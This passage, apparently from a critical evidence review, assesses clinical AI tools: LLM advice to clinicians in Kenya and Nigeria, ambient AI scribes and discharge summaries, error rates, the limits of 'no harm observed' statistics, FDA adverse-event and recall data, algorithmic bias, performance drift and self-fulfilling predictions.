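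Some control officers in the trial probably already knew the tool. Every clinic had version 1 from 2024, and half of the officers in the 2025 study had version 2 until four days before the trial. If the trial assigned officers without regard to the earlier study, about half of its control group had probably just spent up to 11 weeks with the tool. The main paper doesn't report how many had.

Those officers may have kept some good habits. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Control officers also worked alongside colleagues who had the tool, and a configuration error briefly gave some of them access to it. These effects would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any benefit. But they would shrink the difference in notes as well as in outcomes,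 so they don't explain why only the notes clearly improved.

Officers in the trial may have felt less pressure to respond to the alerts, because the trial team did not add incentives to use the tool, as Penda had in March 2025. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups. If officers had worked through the alerts as thoroughly as in the first study, visits would probably have been longer, though the two studies may have measured time differently.

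Penda chose GPT-4o because it answered quickly. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including the GPT-5.4 that Wu and colleagues tested on written cases. A newer model would probably give fewer unsafe suggestions, but it would not make officers follow good advice more fully or create more room to improve outcomes in minor illnesses. A hospital choosing a tool today can't assume that the trial's result applies to a newer model, and the model's makers can't assume that it would benefit patients.

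### Nigeria: doctors who examined the same patients

Neither trials on written cases nor reviews of records can show what a clinician failed to ask. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) therefore had a doctor examine each patient too. The study ran from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and used a different language-model tool.

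A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient first and wrote a plan, then received the model's comments and could revise it. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so neither of the worker's plans affected anyone's care. The doctor later rated both plans without being told which was the revised version. Patients with relevant symptoms were also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

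The workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans. After the model's comments, that share was only 0.9 percentage points lower, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. Revised plans were 2.5 points less likely to leave out a needed medicine but included more tests of little use.

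Three academic doctors then read the notes for 59 of the patients. The table compares their ratings with those of the doctors who had seen these patients.

| Plans judged to have | Academic doctors, before and after AI advice | Doctors who saw the patient, before and after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% and 48% | 93% and 90% |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% and 38% | 90% and 86% |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% and 12% | 47% and 41% |

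All three falls in the academic doctors' ratings were statistically significant, and none of the others was. With only 59 patients, the on-site doctors' ratings are too imprecise to rule out a similar improvement, and the two groups' ratings of long-term harm fell by nearly the same amount. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans very differently. The on-site ratings of 450 patients are stronger evidence that the advice made little difference.

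Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure. The model suggested more care for them, which the academic doctors valued more than the on-site doctors did. It isn't clear who was right. The academic doctors had more training and may have given more weight to the risk of future strokes, while the on-site doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking their tablets.

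The laboratory tests don't depend on either group's opinion. After the model's comments, workers added 27 tests for anaemia, and one (3.7%) was positive. The rate among the patients tested in the study was 10.9%, so the model was poor at picking out who had anaemia. Workers also added 15 urine tests, one of which was positive. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Malaria was rare because the study took place in the dry season. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

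These results come from two clinics, and the workers knew their plans would not be used, which may have made them more willing to try the model's suggestions. The study didn't track patients' health. The on-site doctors judged each plan against their own, so a good idea they hadn't thought of could count as a mistake. They also correctly identified the revised plan more often than expected by chance, though adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

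The study also helps explain why advice that looks sensible may not improve decisions. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Workers accepted about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones.

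The workers' notes were part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the patient's symptoms and examination instead of the worker's, its suggestions about tests came closer to the doctor's choices. Its suggestions about medicines did not improve significantly, and it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

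## Time and paperwork: AI that drafts clinical notes

AI Consult comments on a note that the clinician has typed. Hospitals also use tools called ambient scribes, which draft the note itself. The clinician records the visit, usually on a phone. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript that marks who spoke, and a language model condenses it into the usual sections of a note. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

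*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a tool at Singapore General Hospital that can handle conversations that switch between languages. Some products let the clinician highlight part of the draft to read the transcript or hear the recording behind it, according to JUCM. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, more than 80% of 1,692 US physicians reported using AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries.

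These tools promise less paperwork rather than better treatment, so most studies measure time and burnout.

### Volunteers before and after

The largest improvements come from surveys of clinicians who chose to take part. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians at six US health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share reporting burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%, and clinicians estimated that they spent 0.90 fewer hours a week on after-hours notes. Digital health leaders recruited the clinicians, and the study had no comparison group.

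Clinicians often volunteer because they are struggling with paperwork, so part of their improvement may be regression to the mean. Others volunteer because they are enthusiastic about the technology. Sutter Health in California picked 100 clinicians for its pilot and made sure to include clinical leaders or "medical informatics champions", according to *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*. Results from such a group are weak evidence of how the tool would work for a colleague who dislikes new software.

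*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that burnout in a survey at Mass General Brigham fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in 42 days. But of the 264 clinicians who estimated their use of the drafts, 97 had used them in fewer than a quarter of visits or not at all. This low use is another reason to doubt that the drafts alone produced the 21-point fall.

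Self-reported time has a similar weakness, because clinicians who feel less harried will probably remember working less in the evening. The electronic record gives a better measure because it logs when clinicians are working in it.

### The randomised trials

Two randomised trials used these logs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla or to their usual methods for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a stepped-wedge trial at the University of Wisconsin that gave 66 clinicians a product called Abridge in three waves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

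| | DAX (UCLA) | Nabla (UCLA) | Abridge (Wisconsin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 33.5% of visits | 29.5% of visits | 71% of notes (median) |
| Time writing notes | -1.7% (-9.4% to +5.9%) | -9.5% (-17.2% to -1.8%) | -0.36 hours a day (-0.55 to -0.17) |
| Exhaustion or burnout score | -0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4 (-0.55 to -0.08) | -0.23 on the same scale (-0.46 to +0.01) | -0.44 on a scale of 1 to 5 (-0.62 to -0.25) |

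Participants in the Wisconsin study saved about 22 minutes in an eight-hour day. They had to be willing to use the tool, complete the training and see at least 20 patients a week, which helps explain why they used it so much more than the UCLA physicians did. A hospital that gives an AI scribe to everyone can probably expect results closer to UCLA's.

Low use also diluted the UCLA result. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, note-writing time in those visits fell by about a third (9.5% divided by 29.5%), with a range from 6% to 58%. The gap between Nabla and DAX is about as large as the margin of error, so the trial is weak evidence that either product is better.

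DAX users reported less exhaustion although they saved almost no time. Editing a draft may take less mental effort than writing from memory, as the Wisconsin clinicians described in interviews. But physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who wanted one and didn't get it may have reported more exhaustion out of disappointment. The trials don't show how much each explanation contributed.

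The Wisconsin trial's other main measure, professional fulfilment, rose by 0.14 points (P = 0.04). This did not count as significant because the team had split the usual 5% error allowance between the two measures. The burnout score fell by 0.44 points from an average of 2.49, or about 18%. With that starting average, the trial must have used the 1-to-5 version of the burnout scale. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Cheng, 2026) describes the scale as running from 10 to 50, on which a fall of 0.44 would be trivial.

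Another Wisconsin figure depends on a few extreme values. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports that "work outside of work" fell by 30 minutes, but Afshar and Baumann found that converting the data to an eight-hour day had distorted some entries. For example, a clinician who sees patients for one hour and spends half an hour on notes that evening would count as working four extra hours. When the team dropped the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving in note-writing time remained after a similar check.

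A review published in August 2026, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, includes 13 studies of scribes, of which only these two were randomised. Its pooled estimate for documentation time was a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, but the interval ran from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61, so the estimate doesn't show whether scribes save time. The review also lists the fall in task load with Nabla as statistically significant, although the trial's own interval includes zero.

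### Where the saved minutes go

Suppose a note takes five minutes to type, and reading and correcting a draft takes three. The tool removes all the typing but saves only two minutes per note. Over 20 visits a day that is 40 minutes, though a study that measured only typing would report a saving of 100. If the clinician uses the tool in 30% of visits, the actual saving falls to 12 minutes a day.

Checking takes time even when the draft is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the text in 24 AI-drafted reports but did not feel they had saved time, because they still had to verify everything. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation in simulated primary care visits fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2% with a scribe. The paper's headline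 reduction of 69.1% is the relative drop between those two shares, and the visits as a whole were not significantly shorter.

The same thing happens in real clinics. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 8,600 clinicians, about 20% of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation than the rest, but only 13 fewer in the record as a whole, according to TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time*. Those are reductions of 10% and 3%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the 10% without mentioning the smaller fall in total time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports no difference in time in the record after hours, which casts doubt on the 0.90 hours a week that volunteers estimated.

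University of Chicago researchers found that clinicians who used the AI spent over 15% less time writing notes, and 8.5% less time in the health record overall, than similar clinicians who didn't. In UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*, Kevin Pearlman, a physician who helped lead the study, suggests that someone who sees 20 patients a day and saves two or three minutes on each could recover several hours a week. That would be 40 to 60 minutes a day, about two to four times the savings measured in the Wisconsin trial and the 8,600-clinician study.

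Some of the saved time goes to seeing more patients. Adopters in the 8,600-clinician study saw about half an extra patient a week. According to NEJM Clinician, primary care clinicians spend about one hour on records for each hour with patients. If a visit lasts 20 minutes, half a visit therefore takes about 10 minutes with the patient and 10 on records, or almost a third of the 65 minutes saved in a five-day week. The extra work brought in about $167 a month per clinician.

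AI scribes can also earn or save money through billing and by replacing people, even if clinicians don't finish earlier. In Wisconsin, the diagnosis codes used for billing matched the note better when an AI scribe had drafted it (6.87 against 5.94 out of 10). After the wider launch, the number of clinicians there who used remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the cost fell by $4.4 million.

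The choice of comparison matters here too, because a human scribe may do more of the work than the software. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes when they used an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when they used a human scribe.

Clinicians also choose which visits to record. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, found that Stanford's emergency physicians spent 28% less time on documentation during the shift when they used a scribe. They used it in 11.2% of eligible visits, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of that use. Most of these visits were with less urgent patients who needed no interpreter, and notes on such patients are probably quicker to write even without a scribe.

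### Errors in drafts and in signed notes

An AI-drafted note can leave out something important, add something that nobody said or found, or get a recorded fact wrong. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. Reviewers found omissions in 47% of the summaries, invented content in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%, and only 33% had no errors. Invented content was most common in the plan for the patient's care, and omissions were most common in the history and examination. Most errors had little potential for harm, but three could have caused permanent harm or worse. These results depend heavily on the model version. Only 10% of GPT-3.5's summaries of the same visits were error-free, and models newer than GPT-4 probably make fewer errors.

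The Wisconsin team scored 7,966 AI-drafted notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. The project's plans list a language model as the judge of note quality, and the presentation has no comparable score for notes that clinicians wrote themselves. The score therefore can't support Cheng's conclusion that scribes reduced exhaustion "without compromising documentation quality". In the UCLA trial, physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

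The patient's next doctor reads the signed note, so the number of errors left after editing matters more than the number in the draft. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a randomised trial that measured both at a children's emergency department. Doctors edited 48 of 58 AI drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, leaving 16 in the final documents.

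The difference makes sense, because a doctor who has just seen a child will notice a symptom the child didn't have, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation often looks like a sensible phrase. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Accepting such an error is a form of automation bias, and a high rate of editing does not rule it out. Reviewers rated none of the errors in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the discharge information equally well in both groups. The counts are small and come from one department.

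### The London discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells a patient's GP what happened in hospital and what to do next. In November 2026, Yesil reported in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that AI had outperformed doctors at writing these summaries. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* attributes the result to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a paper in JMIR AI. But that paper covers earlier work, in which the team developed its prompts on 43 hospital stays and tested them on nine. The comparison with doctors is in *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, by Kathleen Goldsmith and colleagues, in JAMA Network Open.

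Goldsmith's team used the records of 1,294 stays at five London hospitals in 2022 and 2023. For 645 of them, GPT-4o mini drafted a new summary from the record. For the other 649, the team used the summary a doctor had written at the time. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries compared the summaries with the records, without knowing which ones AI had written.

| | AI drafts | Doctors' summaries |
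|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
| Score of 3 or more for potential harm, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Score of 3 or more for potential harm, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The study was a retrospective review, so no patients went home with AI-written summaries, despite the word "trial". The harm scores are reviewers' opinions of what an error could lead to. Doctors had already signed the summaries in the right-hand column, yet the reviewers would have sent 30% of them back for more than minor changes. The AI's summaries were therefore better than those hurried doctors produced in 2022 and 2023, which fairly represent ordinary practice but set a low standard.

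The reviewers also approved some potentially harmful drafts. Of the AI drafts, 8% failed the sign-off test, but 26% scored 3 or more for potential harm in the clinical summary. So at least 18% passed despite such a score, and their safety would depend on whether the signing doctor made the right minor changes. The paediatric trial suggests that doctors would miss some of the errors. Judging drafts against the record also favours a model that has read only the record, because a true detail that the doctor knew but nobody had recorded could look like a mistake.

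AI drafts compared less well where doctors wrote better summaries. At a Dutch hospital, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by AI for the same stay, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the AI versions were equally correct and more concise but less complete. The two clinicians who reviewed each summary both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.

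Neither study tested doctors editing AI drafts, which is how hospitals intend to use these tools. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* tested this with simulated cases. Edited drafts scored highest, while unedited drafts scored below notes that clinicians wrote alone on most measures. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), 11 hospital doctors in a ten-week pilot at Stanford used AI-generated text in 57% of 384 discharge notes, and the main concern was missing details.

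### What counts as success

A hospital needs to show that a note-drafting tool reduces clinicians' total work, counting everyone who has access to it, and that the signed notes are at least as accurate as before. It doesn't need to show that the tool saves lives. The right design for testing accuracy is a non-inferiority test, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse the new notes could be and still be acceptable. Goldsmith's team did this for sign-off, although it tested drafts rather than signed summaries. A result of "no difference" is then good news if the confidence interval rules out a serious decline.

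Lower burnout is worthwhile even if the tool saves no time, since *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* links burnout to staff turnover and worse care. Evidence of lower burnout needs a comparison group and more than a month of follow-up, because novelty can also lift morale. If managers fill the saved time with extra appointments, they should judge the tool by its effect on capacity and income, and can't also count that time as rest for clinicians.

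The claim that an AI drafting tool has no clinical effect is more believable for routine visit notes than for discharge summaries. The clinician who signs a visit note often sees the patient again and can catch a mistake. A GP who receives a discharge summary usually wasn't involved in the hospital care, and may stop a drug or skip a test because of what the summary says.

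## How to judge safety when harm is rare or hidden

In the trial of discharge records at a children's emergency department, reviewers found no errors with serious consequences in the signed versions of the 58 records that began as AI drafts. With so few records, the true rate of such errors could still be one in 20, even though a hospital could truthfully report "no serious errors".

### What "no harm was observed" is worth

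If a harm affects a share p of patients, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would leave all n patients unharmed less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest rate they can't rule out, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This rule works for more than 30 patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

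If an audit of 100 cases finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 1,000 cases, it could be as high as 0.3%. A study needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, and few case studies are that large. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) says the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya reported no serious adverse events related to the tool. About half of the trial's 9,691 patients saw a clinician who had the tool, so the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000. Across the clinics' 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients.

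*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to parts of the sample. If 40 of 1,000 unharmed patients were over 85, the limit is 7.5% for that age group, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample.

But the 3/n limit accounts only for chance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients. If staff record only a third of the harms that occur, the limit is three times as high. Penda's audit of 100 uses of AI Consult found no harmful advice, which implies a rate of at most 3%. A later panel put the rate at 7.8%, and no formula corrects for reviewers with different standards.

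The rule also assumes that someone would recognise that the tool caused the harm. Suppose 2% of patients have a bad outcome without the tool and 2.2% have one with it. The tool then harms 1 patient in 500, which is 20 times the rate in the 1 in 10,000 example. But no single case would look unusual, so a trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

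### Where harm hides

When a warning system misses a patient, it shows no alert, and the patient's record looks like that of anyone whose illness doctors caught late. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose heart scan analysis came back negative in January 2019. The error was discovered only because the patient later had serious chest pain and another scan. To find missed cases, a hospital has to start with the patients who had the event and check whether the tool flagged them, because a list of alerts leaves out the patients the tool missed.

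A tool can also harm patients it never assessed. At Michigan, Epic's second sepsis model would raise about 1,630 false alerts per 10,000 encounters. If a nurse spends five minutes on each, those alerts take about 136 hours of nursing time away from other patients. One of those patients may get pain relief or an antibiotic late, but nobody would connect the delay to a sepsis alert for someone else.

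False positives can lengthen waiting lists in the same way. Suppose a heart clinic can do 100 scans a week and already receives 100 referrals a week. A new tool adds 20 weekly referrals, most of them for healthy people. After ten weeks the clinic has a backlog of 200 scans, and every new patient waits two weeks longer, including those whose GPs never used the tool.

Harm from unnecessary treatment may appear only in another department's figures, as with the extra *Clostridioides difficile* infections in the SCREEN trial. A case study that reported only time to antibiotics would have presented the extra prescribing as a success.

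An average can hide poor results in a small group. If a tool catches 90% of cases among 95% of patients and 60% of cases among the other 5%, and the condition is equally common in both groups, its overall sensitivity is 88.5%. Buyers can rarely check for this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 AI devices and found that 31 described the demographic make-up of the people tested. A tool can also perform worse for one group because its input data are less accurate for that group. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. A deterioration score that uses those readings would repeat the error.

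### An algorithm that used cost to measure need

The best-known case of hidden unfairness involves software that many US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of one such algorithm, which gave each patient a risk score. The hospital they studied automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme.

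At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while White patients with the same score had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients, partly because they had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore ranked them as less needy than those White patients.

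The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Obermeyer's team found it only by comparing the scores with a different measure, the patients' illnesses. Choosing equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those automatically identified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study shows unfair selection, but not how many people were harmed, because it did not measure how much health the overlooked patients lost.

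The developer confirmed the finding on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that gap by 84%. Reporters identified the product as one sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum called the study's conclusion misleading because cost was only one of the measures the product offered. New York's health and insurance regulators asked UnitedHealth to investigate and to show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

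In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The fault in this algorithm was in what it predicted, so checking its inputs would not have revealed it. A reader of a case study should therefore ask what the developer trained the model to predict and whether some patients could need care without having the recorded outcome. For example, a model trained to predict hospital admissions will underrate the needs of patients who can't get to a hospital.

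### Adverse-event reports

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. A recall, by contrast, means that a manufacturer has removed or corrected a product. For software, the correction is often an update.

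Lin et al. and Babic et al. counted adverse-event reports. Two other papers focused on recalls: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer et al., 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026).

| Study | AI devices examined | Adverse-event reports | Devices recalled |
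|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 489, about 36 devices | 40 (5.8%) |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 | Not counted |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | Not counted | 60 (6.3%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Reports about 52 devices | 43 (4.8%) |

The totals differ because the teams covered different dates and matched reports to devices in different ways. In all four studies, most devices have no reports, but this is weak evidence that they are safe.

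Most of the reports come from a few products. Two product types, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose meter linked to a phone app, account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic's team found. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but that can't be right, because the four largest product types in its table account for only 82%. A product with more reports isn't necessarily worse. Its manufacturer may be unusually diligent about reporting or have far more users, and MAUDE doesn't record how often anyone uses a device.

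The categories also don't reliably show what happened. MAUDE lists two deaths among the 943 reports, both of glucose meter users, but the reports either describe the death as unrelated or give no sign that the device was involved. The false-negative heart scan analysis is listed as an injury, although the manufacturer traced it to an analyst's mistake. In 73% of the reports, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional, and no report gave the location of the event.

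Even a complete report would rarely identify the software as the cause. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient doesn't have it, the model may still be right, since one in five such patients should not have it. Wrong probabilities can be detected only across many patients, while MAUDE collects reports about single events. It has no category for a model that has become less accurate over time or works worse for one group. Staff who find a tool useless tend to ignore it, which isn't a reportable event. Software that isn't legally a device, such as some decision support, isn't covered by the reporting duty.

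The FDA's counts of reports for all kinds of device from May to September 2026 show the same difficulty. There were 67,215 reports marked as having no identified device or use problem, and 9,388 marked as a computer software problem. The most common label, with 161,618 reports, was an incorrect or imprecise result, which could describe either a faulty test strip or a misread scan.

Some manufacturers also send the FDA summaries instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in The BMJ of these summaries for all kinds of devices. The study found that 11% of the summaries wrongly gave the number of events as one, which left out nearly 12,000 events.

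### The Reuters investigation

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of injuries involving AI devices, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's AI list. At least 115 of those reports, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

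The most serious cases involved TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the three years or so it was on the market before its maker added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 in about four years afterward. At least ten people were injured in that later period. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery and are suing, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal link.

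Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate. But Reuters did not say how many operations used TruDi in each period. If surgeons used it ten times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and lawsuits may prompt people to report older incidents. The patients' case depends on what the screen showed during their operations, and Reuters could not see the surgeon's records because a court order protects them.

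### What recalls add

Recalls are better evidence of a real fault, since the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting, but they don't show that the AI failed. Lin's team found that 75% of 113 recalls involved software, but the recalls also included a cracked probe handle, low battery life and grease that left marks on head scans. The FDA's list includes many scanners that contain some AI. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, imaging systems such as CT and ultrasound machines make up 399 of its 1,614 entries. Ren's team found that 12.1% of products that combined hardware and software had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

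Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors. They found that 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This suggests that problems surface soon after release, but many AI devices had reached the market only recently, so any recalls they had so far had to be early. The team also counted a recall once for each device it covered, so one fault in a product family could count several times. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

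Both recall studies found more recalls among devices without clinical testing. In Ren's data, the rates were 7.8% without a clinical study and 2.6% with one. The difference was less clear after adjustment for the type of device and its reported problems. The paper's main finding is that missing information about testing raises the risk of recall. The estimated increase is 39%, but the interval runs from a 16% lower risk to one about 3.5 times as high.

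Ren's figures also show that incident reporting misses many faulty devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or among the safety notices of 18 European countries. Manufacturers may have found some of those faults through their own testing, and the team may have failed to match some names. Even so, a hospital that searched both sources before the recalls would have found no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

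### Changes after deployment

A tool that was safe when a hospital tested it can become less accurate as patients, record-keeping or software change, which researchers call performance drift. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank more than 5 million patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. They applied the same formula to each year's records from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of patients ranked at highest risk, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false positives. The share did not change significantly between 2016 and 2018. It was 15.7% for scores from December 2019, whose 90-day outcomes ran until March 2020, so most of the fall came before the pandemic could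 have had much effect.

The model ranked patients almost as well in the last year as in the first. In both years, the tenth of veterans it ranked at highest risk included about 48% of all those who went into hospital or died. But the share of veterans who did so fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 14.4%. Many people avoided hospitals during the pandemic, so some of the last year's "false positives" may have been seriously ill at home. A hospital that sees its share of correct alerts fall should check whether the condition has become rarer, or harder to record, before concluding that the model has become worse.

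Changes to record systems can do more damage because they may go unnoticed. Suppose a laboratory starts sending lactate results under a new name and a sepsis model no longer recognises them. The model treats every patient as untested, so scores fall and the ward gets fewer alerts, which nurses may take as an improvement. A sudden fall in alerts therefore deserves as much attention as a sudden rise.

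Software versions also change often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received version updates. The equipment that supplies the AI's data changes too. In the British breast-screening programme, an upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled recalls. Developers can often correct drift by refitting the model to recent patients, but those patients' records also contain the effects of the model's own alerts.

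### When success makes the model look wrong

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 20% risk of cardiac arrest, and doesn't flag another 9,000 who each have a 2% risk. Staff treat every flagged patient, and the treatment halves their risk.

| | Before staff act on alerts | After staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests among the 1,000 flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Arrests among the other 9,000 | 180 | 180 |
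| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% |

The model is exactly as good as before and has helped to prevent 100 arrests, but both measures of accuracy have fallen. A monitoring team that looked only at these measures would conclude that the model had drifted. If the developers then retrained it on the new records, it would learn that such patients have a 10% risk. With an alert threshold of 15%, it would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them, and there would be 100 more arrests. Retraining again would restore the alerts, and the cycle could repeat.

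Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh described this problem in their 2019 article *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…*. Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated its size in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They took a model that predicts deaths and retrained it on records altered to show the effect of staff acting on its warnings. At a fixed sensitivity of 90%, one round of retraining lowered the model's specificity by 9% to 39%, depending on assumptions about how often staff respond and how well treatment works. A tool whose alerts change nothing would not have this problem.

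A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, and ten of them would survive with intensive treatment. If doctors trust the model and withhold that treatment as futile, all 100 die. The model then looks more accurate, although ten patients died because doctors acted on its predictions. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still rank patients well afterwards.

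A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match what happens, so that 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. The same paper shows that, under its assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. In the example above, 200 arrests among the 1,000 flagged patients after deployment would mean that staff's response had made no difference. In a real hospital, a benefit could be hidden if patients were sicker after deployment, so steady calibration doesn't prove that a tool is useless, but vendors shouldn't present it as proof that the tool works.

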